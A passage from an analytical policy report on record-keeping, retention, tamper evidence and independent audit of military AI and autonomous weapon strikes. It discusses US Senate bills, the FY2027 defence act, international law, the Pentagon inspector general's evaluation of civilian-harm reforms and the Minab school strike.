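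Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), S. 4697, requires nearly the same records as Kelly's bill but omits the qualifier "to the maximum extent practicable". A munition that destroyed the only copy of its log would probably violate this requirement, because nobody could review the attack. The manufacturer would have to make the memory survive the impact or have the weapon transmit its records beforehand. Without the qualifier, a duty to keep records could therefore limit which weapons a force may use.

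Schiff's bill also bars an uncrewed weapon that has lost its communications link from selecting and engaging targets, or types of target, that an authorised operator has not already selected. It is unclear whether this would have stopped the hypothetical munition. The software chose the lorry without a link, but the commander had selected rocket launchers as a type of target before launch. If the rule did not apply, the attack could go ahead without a link, which is when a log is most likely to be lost.

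Under the bill, the records must identify the commander accountable for the attack. This would partly fix the gap in the hypothetical log, which lists only operator 0417. But the bill defines this commander as the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the weapon, and one name may cover a class of attacks. The log could list a general for every strike and still omit the officer who drew the search area around houses.

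Under the bill, three senior officials would have to verify that a new weapon provides "secure logging to enable traceability" before it enters service. The bill does not define "secure". It separately requires "anti-tamper mechanisms", but in the US military this term usually refers to measures that stop an enemy from taking a captured weapon apart and copying its technology. These measures might not reveal changes that the weapon's own operators make to its log.

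The bill's exceptions could leave important evidence unrecorded. Its record-keeping rules do not apply to unarmed platforms, such as the surveillance drone in the earlier example that filmed a motionless man and an ambulance. They also do not apply to software whose only purpose and outcome is to identify potential targets. In Barisha, Maven's software detected a van and people decided to attack it. A tool that only detected the van might be exempt, so investigators might never learn what label it had displayed.

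However, the bill would give Congress more information about deaths. Twice a year, six committees would receive after-action reports on significant uses of military AI, detailing critical incidents, including those that killed or injured civilians. A separate annual report would list gaps in the equipment needed for audits and forensic work.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), S. 4656, is the only one of the three bills that mentions retention. It would require a senior official to confirm in writing, before a high-consequence AI system is used in operations, that the system has "logging, auditability, and record-retention mechanisms" good enough for investigations. High-consequence systems include software that recommends targets for lethal attacks. However, the bill sets no retention period, and the requirement applies only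 "as appropriate to the application", so an official could approve a system that kept its logs for thirty days.

Gillibrand's bill would also require records of the commander's intent and the limits of the mission, as appropriate. These would help investigators judge proportionality, which they cannot do from a flight log alone. Companies that supply the most capable AI models would have 72 hours to report certain security incidents, including unauthorised changes to monitoring systems. The bill would ban most autonomous weapons unless Congress approved them individually, so its logging rule would mainly affect decision-support systems and defensive weapons.

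### The annual defence bill

Proposals like these have the best chance of becoming law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress passes each year. The act for fiscal 2026 contained nearly two dozen AI provisions, according to LawAI, a legal research group. One requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models that the Pentagon uses. These assessments could provide error rates, which flight logs lack, but they do not record attacks.

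In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons into its draft for fiscal 2027. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft largely follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed and includes substantial parts of Kelly's. The draft would require systems to record the data and logic used to select targets. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The testing office that would have to check the weapons faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

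The committee's text, *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would create almost the same incident repository as Kelly's bill but leaves out the twice-yearly classified briefing. Instead, until 2037, the Secretary would send the defence committees an annual report on how the department was carrying out the section. That report could describe procedures without mentioning any incidents.

Its definition of an autonomous weapon could also be disputed. A weapon does not count as autonomous merely because it uses "autonomous terminal guidance" to find and track a class of target that a person designated before launch. The commander of the hypothetical munition had designated rocket launchers, so a lawyer might argue that the munition falls outside the definition, even though its software picked out the lorry without help. The better reading is that terminal guidance means steering in the last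 stage of flight, and that searching a town's outskirts for half an hour goes beyond that. A separate clause on AI that helps to acquire targets might cover the munition in any case, but a duty to keep records should not depend on such an argument.

Under another clause, the section does not prevent the rapid development and deployment of military AI in a crisis, conflict or war. A commander could invoke this clause to deploy weapons before their recorders were ready, even though these weapons are most likely to kill civilians in wartime. The clause also describes the section as "temporary in nature", to last until the technology needs less direct oversight.

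A House Armed Services Committee draft contained a section to update the policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems. Representative Ronny Jackson proposed a pilot programme, listed in the committee's *Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation En Bloc Package #1* (2026), to evaluate commercial tools that verify that a human authorised a consequential action and identify that person. The stated aim was to improve cybersecurity and physical security, but the tools could also help with weapon logs. If operator 0417 had to sign each command with a personal key, nobody without that key could later record another person's order under 0417.

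The House passed its version of the defense bill on 22 July. On 8 December the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text negotiated by the two chambers, titled *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026) called it a compromise bill the next day. Both chambers still had to pass it and the president had to sign it before it could become law. Negotiators can drop or rewrite any clause from a committee's draft, so the Senate text from June shows what the committee wanted but may differ from what the Pentagon will have to record.

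### International rules

The international duty to investigate suspected war crimes, described earlier, does not include a duty to equip weapons with recorders. Additional Protocol I requires commanders to report breaches to the competent authorities, and European human rights law requires investigators to take reasonable steps to secure evidence. Both duties begin after something appears to have gone wrong, when it is too late to start recording. In 2019, the ICRC and the Geneva Academy published non-binding guidelines that recommend that armed forces record their operations.

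Article 36 of the same protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Reviewers often have to assume that a force will use the weapon in a certain way, such as only at sea or far from towns. They could make a log a condition of approval so that someone could later check whether the assumption held. Article 36 does not require them to do this or to publish the review.

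The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than fifty states have endorsed it, but it is not legally binding. It calls for methods, data sources and documentation that a state's own "relevant defense personnel" can audit. This closely resembles the Pentagon's "traceable" principle. Both are weak because they concern how developers made the system, and because the auditors work for the defence establishment whose conduct may be in question.

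Governments at the United Nations agreed in 2019 on eleven guiding principles for autonomous weapons. Under these principles, people remain responsible for decisions to use the weapons, and states should ensure accountability through a responsible chain of command. The principles do not specify any records. Delegates have since worked on a draft of possible treaty provisions, known as the rolling text. The draft is not binding because the November 2026 conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

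The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable or that target people, and to limit the targets, duration, area and scale of attacks by all others. These limits would be hard to enforce without logs. For example, if a treaty allowed a munition to search an area of four by three kilometres for thirty minutes, the best evidence that it had stayed within those limits would be its own record of times and positions. A treaty could require tamper-evident records and some outside custody without immediate disclosure, as in Gubrud and Altmann's scheme, in which inspectors hold the hashes of secret attack records.

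The EU AI Act has detailed logging rules, but it exempts AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. High-risk systems covered by the act must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and users must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and regulators can demand access. Certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other features must log the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who checked the result. Because of the exemption, the act would not require similar military software to log who confirmed a match before an air strike.

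| Text | Must a log exist? | Required content | Retention | Tamper evidence | Outside access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal records law | Not for every attack | Adequate documentation of decisions | Set by an approved schedule | Audit trails in record systems | National Archives; the public in part |
| Directive 3000.09 and Pentagon AI principles | No | Auditable technology, data sources and design | No period | No | None |
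| Kelly's bill | Where practicable | Target data, decision logic, operators' actions | No period | No | Congress gets briefings |
| Schiff's bill | Yes, with exceptions | The same, plus the accountable commander | No period | "Secure logging", undefined | Congress gets reports |
| Gillibrand's bill | As appropriate | Enough for an investigation | Required, but no period | No | Congress gets notices and briefings |
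| 2023 Political Declaration | No | Auditable methods, data and documents | No period | No | None |
| EU AI Act (civilian systems only) | Yes, if high-risk | Events relevant to risks and monitoring | At least six months | No explicit rule | Regulators |

Even the EU's minimum of six months would be far too short for cases like El Burr and Hawija, where footage led to new findings years later. None of the three Senate bills gives an outside body a right to the logs themselves, and members of Congress would receive only summaries written by the Pentagon.

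### Objections to compulsory logging

Cost is the weakest objection to requiring logs on most weapons. Suppose a small attack drone costs $500, and a memory chip and a processor that can sign log entries add $15. A force that bought 100,000 drones a year would pay an extra $1.5 million on a purchase of $50 million. Staff to store, search and protect the logs would probably cost more than the chips, but analysts would need to read only the logs that match a claim or are selected for a random check.

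Weight is a more serious problem. If the same drone carries 1.5 kilograms and a crash-proof recorder weighs 300 grams, the recorder takes up a fifth of the payload. A law that required one on every expendable drone would shorten flights or shrink warheads, and armed forces would resist it with some reason. However, much of the important evidence can be stored at the control station, which adds no weight to the drone. This includes the software version, the rules, the no-strike list, the search area and the names of the people who approved them before launch. For the hypothetical attack, such a record would show who had allowed the munition to search around houses without a link, but not that it misidentified a lorry as a launcher.

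A duty to transmit records during flight could also get the weapon shot down, because the enemy can detect its radio signals. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by requiring the weapon to stay silent until its final dive and then send a short message, when the enemy has little time to react. The control station only has to receive the message, so the operator's location need not be revealed. Jamming could still block the message, and the enemy might learn to look for a transmission just before impact. The rule would therefore need an exception for blocked messages and a requirement to log each failure at the control station, so that investigators could see how often a unit relied on the exception.

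Finally, an enemy might capture the log. Engineers can reduce this risk with public-key encryption. The weapon carries a key that can encrypt entries but not decrypt them, and the decryption key stays at headquarters. Enemy soldiers who recovered the memory would find only unreadable data. They might still extract the target profiles and thresholds from the weapon's software, but forbidding logs would not prevent that, because the weapon needs those profiles and thresholds to work.

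Some commanders may worry that they would be collecting evidence against their own troops while an enemy kept no records. That could happen, but a force with complete logs can also refute a false accusation, for instance by proving that its munition landed three kilometres from a hospital. Outsiders will find this more convincing if the law requires the force to keep every log, because it then cannot keep only the ones that help its case.

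None of these objections justifies leaving out a retention period. Ten years of event entries from the 1,000 drones in the earlier example would fit on 65 hard disks of 20 terabytes each, or fewer than 200 with two back-up copies. Congress could require ten years for event entries and a shorter period for video, with an automatic extension whenever someone reports a civilian death near the place and time of an attack.

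## Independent audit and the power to disclose

A law can require a force to keep its logs for ten years without giving outsiders the right to read them. In most of the cases described so far, outsiders learned what a record contained only because a newspaper sued or an inquiry kept asking. Under a system of independent audit, a body outside the control of the unit or command being examined would check the records routinely.

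### Four powers

To be independent in practice, an auditor needs the power to obtain raw records, keep a copy of them, choose what to examine and publish the results.

An auditor who cannot obtain raw records has to rely on other people's accounts of them. The Sorgdrager commission could only ask the Dutch defence ministry for the Hawija video, and the ministry replied that it no longer existed. If the commission's staff had been able to search the archive at Leeuwarden, they might have found the file in 2022 rather than learning of it in 2025.

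A copy protects the auditor against later changes to the original. British military police had a written agreement that nobody would alter the special forces server before they took it, but a contractor wiped its deleted files. A full copy of the disk, made on the day of the agreement, would have preserved those files.

An auditor's power to choose which strikes to examine matters because problems may be rare. Suppose a force carries out 1,000 strikes in a year, and in 20 of them the official report contradicts the log. An auditor who picks 100 strikes at random has about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 20. If the command picks the 100 strikes, it could leave out all 20.

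An auditor who cannot publish findings can only try to persuade the people being audited. If only some of the findings can be published, readers must rely on someone else's choice of what to include. The Pentagon, for example, released only a summary of the Baghuz review.

Existing auditors have these powers to very different degrees:

| Auditor | Obtain raw records | Hold a copy | Choose what to examine | Publish |
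|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house civilian-harm office | Yes, in principle | Yes, inside the command | No | No |
| US inspector general | Usually | Yes | Usually | Yes, with redactions |
| Legislature | If a majority insists | Sometimes | Yes | Yes, apart from secrets |
| Court | For the case before it | Yes | No | Yes, apart from secrets |
| British public inquiry | Yes | Yes | Within terms a minister sets | Yes, within limits |
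| Outside group such as Airwars | No | Only of its own material | Yes | Yes |

In-house offices have the closest access and handle the most cases, but they work for the commander whose forces carried out the strike, and that commander controls what happens to their findings. Airwars can investigate and publish freely but has no right to see the logs. Correcting the El Burr count required both outsiders, who supplied new information, and insiders, who had the footage.

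An inspector general works inside a US government department but reports to Congress as well as to the department's head. The Pentagon's inspector general can demand documents and publish reports, but the law lets the defence secretary stop an audit that requires sensitive operational plans or intelligence if he considers this necessary for national security. The inspector general must then tell Congress. The president can also dismiss an inspector general, as Donald Trump did with the Pentagon's in January 2025.

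Members of Congress do not need a security clearance to see classified material, as the correspondent Lisa Desjardins noted in PBS's *What's in the massive spending bill giving the military more funding*. She was discussing footage of an attack on an alleged drug boat, and said that members' access depended on whether the Pentagon chose to show it to them. A committee can issue a subpoena, but this usually takes a majority, and the president's party often holds it.

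Courts have forced the release of many of the documents described earlier, including the assessment of the Barisha strike. But courts can only hear cases that someone brings, and US freedom of information law exempts properly classified records. A British public inquiry is the strongest auditor in the table because it can compel witnesses and documents. It is also the rarest, because a minister decides whether to set one up and usually does so only years after the events.

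### The inspector general's evaluation

In May 2026 the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General (2026) published an evaluation of the civilian-harm reforms that followed the Kabul strike. The 2022 action plan divided 11 objectives into 133 actions, all due by 30 September 2025, the end of the fiscal year. The Pentagon had not fully implemented any of the objectives.

That result makes the work look worse than it was, because the auditors used a strict standard. If the plan assigned an action to every command, they counted the action as complete only when every command had finished it, and they counted an objective as complete only when all its actions were. In February 2025 the auditors rated most objectives "mostly complete". Because of a clerical error, the number is given as seven in the main text and six in an appendix.

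The reversal that followed is more serious. In February 2025 the acting head of policy and the Secretary of the Army separately proposed to close or shrink the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trains and advises the commands. In May the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law that requires it to run the Center. By April 2026 Hegseth had not announced a decision, but his subordinates had stopped much of the work. The plan's steering committee last met in December 2024. One command had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and duties by March 2025. The Center lost many of its staff and leaders.

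The Army also stopped paying for a casualty data platform that was due to enter use on 1 October 2025. It would have stored reports of civilian harm, assessments, investigations and condolence payments from all commands in one format. An auditor could have used it to compare how often each command rejected claims, and for what reasons, without asking each command for its files. Its designers meant it to serve three of the nine purposes set out in the Center's founding law. The Army might have missed the deadline even with the money, because although the main text describes the platform as on track, the appendix records that people who tested it found it unusable.

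The auditors had trouble getting access, even though they worked for the same department. The commands reported their own progress through a tracking tool, and an official in the policy office admitted that its data was incomplete and inaccurate. The policy office refused to let the auditors use the tool or watch a steering committee meeting. The Joint Staff insisted that it had checked the commands' reports and had required documents as proof, but the auditors could not confirm this. They based their ratings on two site visits, public and restricted sources, and answers and documents from the commands. This is better evidence than unsupported claims, but the commands had some choice over what to send.

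The auditors recommended that the Pentagon draw up a plan to comply with the two laws on civilian casualties, including the staff and tools it would need. Elbridge Colby, the Under Secretary for Policy, replied that the Pentagon already complied because it had appointed the senior official required by one law and still had full-time staff at the Center required by the other. The auditors answered that the laws also require the official to develop the policy and oversee compliance with it, and the Center to perform specific tasks. They have the better argument, since on Colby's reading the Pentagon could comply with a Center that had staff but did none of those tasks.

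The auditors also recommended that the Joint Staff send the commands sample guidance and training materials more quickly. The Joint Staff said it already shared such materials and could not speed up the process without lowering its quality. It asked the auditors to delete several criticisms but gave them no new evidence. Both recommendations remained unresolved, and an inspector general cannot enforce them.

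A less prominent finding was that the Joint Staff had never set minimum standards for civilian-harm assessments, such as a list of questions to answer or sources to consult. An assessor can therefore close a case without asking for the weapon's log. A standard form with a line for the log's reference number would fix this at almost no cost.

The evaluation does not report that the programme was restored. Colby expected to finish reviewing the Center by the end of January 2026 and the wider policy by the end of December. In the meantime, both laws remain in force.

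The auditors sent the Pentagon their draft on 30 September 2025. US forces then hit a school before the auditors published the final version on 13 May 2026.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a US Tomahawk cruise missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026), it was the deadliest reported strike of the war.

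Published counts of the dead differ, and none is a finding by the force that fired the missile. The Washington Times (2026) reported more than 150. Stassis (2026), in *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing*, reported 165 or more, mostly schoolgirls, and ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) gave more than 165. Iran's state broadcaster reported 168 in PressTV's *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026). A letter from 25 senators, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), cites reports of at least 175 dead, about 120 of them children. The senators write that, if this is correct, no US military action since 1991 has killed or injured so many civilians in one incident.

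The Pentagon began investigating the strike in March and interviewed service members involved in it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays a CNN report. The investigators reportedly submitted their report in April. When a reporter asked President Trump about it in June, he said, "I could have a report for you tomorrow," and referred the question to Hegseth. In July senior officials were still reviewing the report, and the Pentagon had put off a separate review of the intelligence behind the strike.

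The senators' letter of 13 July summarises press reports that the senators treat as unconfirmed. According to these reports, an analyst noted as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school. The analyst entered the remark in a digital intelligence tool that was not connected to the database planners use to develop targets. Analysts reviewed the site several more times, but nobody updated the database. Before the strike, the system also displayed warnings that the intelligence was old, which people allegedly ignored for the sake of "expediency".

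If these reports are right, a record that could have saved the school had existed for up to seven years, but the planners did not see it. The missile's log would not reveal this, because it would show a Tomahawk that flew to its assigned coordinates and exploded as intended. An auditor would need the analyst's dated note, the database's change history, and a log of the warnings that includes who dismissed them. The error also seems to predate the cuts to the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff, so blaming the strike on those cuts would require more evidence. However, Joint Staff and command officials had told the inspector general that the cuts would increase the risk of civilian casualties and failed strikes.

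The Maven Smart System's role in the Minab strike is unclear. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and that officials have blamed the strike partly on overreliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, as The Next Web reported that month. A supplier may therefore be unable to say what its own product did.

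People ordered the strike, whatever part Maven played. An auditor could usefully ask whether the software proposed the school as a target or only displayed a target already in the database, and whether the warnings about old intelligence appeared on the screen. The auditor might be able to answer both questions from Maven's records within hours.

The senators asked for the full, unredacted investigation, an unclassified version for the public, a plan to prevent similar errors, and a briefing, all by 20 July. Reuters covered the demand the same day in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). None of the four requests would give Congress the logs, so members could not check whether the investigators had overlooked something.

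In September PressTV, Iran's state broadcaster, reported that US officials knew within hours that their own forces were responsible for the strike (*Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike*, 2026). It cited officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation. PressTV has an obvious interest in the story, and the Pentagon has not confirmed it. But the claim is plausible, because analysts also recognised within hours that the Kabul strike had killed children. If it is true, Trump probably already had better information available when he suggested that the missile might have been Iran's.

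By 26 November, nine months after the strike, the Pentagon had still not released its findings, according to Newsweek. By then the public had several death tolls, leaked accounts of the cause and a letter containing many questions.

### Clauses that tie money to release

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make the Pentagon release records of civilian harm. A clause in its draft of the annual defence bill would limit Hegseth's office to 25 per cent of its travel money until the committee received the civilian-harm investigations of Minab and of three 2025 strikes in Yemen. According to Stassis, the clause also covers unedited video of the attacks on boats and an investigation of the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president.

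Representative Sam Liccardo proposed similar wording in the House. Under his *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, "not more than 25 percent may be obligated or expended" until both armed services committees have the unredacted investigations. The House committee's own bill was milder and required reporting on the Minab investigation, according to a summary by the House Armed Services Committee Democrats.

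The percentage withheld determines when such a clause starts to restrict travel. The fiscal year begins on 1 October, so an office that spends its travel money evenly would use up the first 25 per cent by the end of December. The previous year's defence act withheld only 25 per cent, to obtain video of the boat strikes, so the office could have travelled as usual until the end of June.

Even the weaker version seems to have partly worked. The Washington Times (2025) reported on 17 December that Hegseth was due to provide the video to the two armed services committees that day, and attributed this to the restriction on his budget. Public anger over the attack may also have contributed. But Hegseth refused to release the footage to the public and showed it only to committee members. Six months later, senators were again demanding unedited video. Members who have watched a recording once in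 a closed room cannot compare it with a log that turns up later.

The 2026 Senate clause would go further. The Washington Times notes that it requires all the supporting documents. If the investigators of the Minab strike used Maven's records, those would presumably have to go to the committee too, but the clause would not cover the records if the investigators never asked for them.

Myers (2026), in *Congress is putting Iran war and counter-cartel oversight, and more, into law*, describes the negotiated defence bill of 8 December as an attempt to rein in Hegseth, but the bill cannot compel any disclosure until it becomes law.

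A more basic limit is that legislators can write these clauses only about strikes they have heard of. Minab was too large to go unnoticed, but if a drone kills three people in a remote house and the official report omits them, nobody in Congress will know of an investigation to demand, and there may not be one. Finding such cases requires routine audits of random samples.

### The comparison with aviation

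Investigators of civilian air crashes routinely get access to the flight recorder. Under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, the country where an aircraft crashed leads the investigation, and the countries of the airline and the manufacturer may send representatives. The investigators should produce a preliminary report within 30 days and a final one within a year if possible. Their purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame.

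The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the United States, can take possession of the recorder, keep the data, decide what to test and publish its findings. The law protects some sensitive material, so the board may publish a transcript of what the pilots said but not the recording. The law also bars the use of the board's reports in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to obstruct the board's investigations.

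By these standards, a preliminary report on Minab was due on 30 March 2026. It could have given the time, the weapon and the fact that US forces had fired it, without naming any intelligence source. The final report would be due by the end of February 2027. Complex investigations take time, but the silence in the first months looks worst against these standards.

When the US Air Force loses an aircraft, it holds two investigations. A safety board takes confidential statements to find the cause quickly, and a second board gathers its own evidence and writes a public report. A similar arrangement would suit strikes that kill civilians. Operators could speak candidly to the first board, and the second could establish facts for relatives and prosecutors to use.

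The analogy with air crash investigations fails in several ways. After a crash, everyone agrees that something went wrong. The missile at Minab worked, so an investigation has to examine why people chose the target, and this involves the intelligence that the military most wants to protect. States also have a duty to prosecute serious war crimes, so a system designed to avoid assigning blame cannot be the only one.

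Crash investigators can usually examine the wreckage, and the airline's passenger list shows who was aboard. After an air strike, the attacker often cannot reach the site, and the main dispute may be whether the dead were civilians. Airlines also lose customers when their aircraft crash, but an attacking military faces no such commercial pressure from the people it bombs.

The rule about who leads an investigation would be hard to apply in war, because it would put Iran in charge of the inquiry into Minab. The rule can also work poorly in civil aviation, when it gives control of the inquiry to the state that fired the missile. In January 2020 Iranian air defences shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran and killed all 176 people on board. Iran led the investigation because the crash was on its territory, and specialists in Paris did not read the flight recorders until July. Canada, which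 had lost dozens of citizens, complained that Iran's final report did not explain why the missile crew had fired.

### Custody, secrecy and whistleblowers

Armed forces need secrecy that airlines do not, but auditors can examine secret records without publishing them. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, has security-cleared inspectors who check how the intelligence agencies use surveillance. He then reports the results with the secret parts removed. Cleared auditors of air strikes could publish numbers instead of logs. For example, they might report each year that they had sampled 100 strikes and found 91 complete logs that agreed with the official reports and three that did not, and that they could not obtain the other six.

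Readers would have to trust those numbers, and auditors who work closely with a military for years may come to share its outlook. Limiting auditors' terms would help, as would requiring them to publish how many times a command refused them access. Outsiders learned how weak the evidence was only because the Pentagon's inspector general reported that officials had kept him out of the tracking tool.

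The auditors also need the log to survive until they ask for it, which depends on who holds it. The hash commitments described earlier reveal changes to a log, but they cannot restore a destroyed one. Within a day of each strike, a force could therefore deposit an encrypted copy of the log with an archive that is outside the chain of command and cannot read it.

The force could control who can open the copy by splitting the decryption key, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7. The force picks a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*. It gives the inspector general the point (1, 10), an audit office that works for Congress the point (2, 13), and the command the point (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the axis at 7. One holder alone learns nothing about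 the key, because a line can be drawn from a single point to any value on the axis. Real systems use the same principle with enormous numbers and slightly different arithmetic.

With this arrangement, the command could not veto an audit, because the other two parties could open the log without its share of the key. Neither of them could leak the log alone. A dishonest force might still deposit meaningless data, so the auditors would have to open a few logs at random each month. Every extra copy of the log also gives foreign hackers another target, although they would need to break into two more places to obtain the key.

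Most military secrets lose value with time, so the law could also set dates for release. US rules generally declassify records automatically after 25 years, so parents in Minab would have to wait until the end of 2051 for the records of the strike. Under a shorter schedule, the basic facts of a strike could be published after 30 days, the findings after a year, and the log itself once the weapon's software was out of use. A commander who wanted more time would have to apply to someone outside the command and give reasons.

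When all of this fails, the public depends on people who speak up. Much of what the public knows about the cause of the Minab strike comes from officials who talked to reporters. US law forbids reprisals against members of the armed forces who report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general, but it does not protect those who give classified records to the press. Daniel Hale, a former Air Force analyst, was sentenced in 2021 to 45 months in prison for leaking documents about drone strikes. One document showed that, during five months of an operation in Afghanistan, nearly nine in ten people killed were not the intended targets.

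Governments have reason to punish leaks, since a leaker may not know which detail will expose an informant. That makes working official channels more important, and in the Baghuz case they failed. The New York Times reported in 2021 that Dean Korsak, an Air Force lawyer, told the units involved to preserve their video and later took his concerns to the inspector general and the Senate Armed Services Committee. Gene Tate, who worked on the case in the inspector general's office, said that he had criticised the lack of action and that the office had forced him out.
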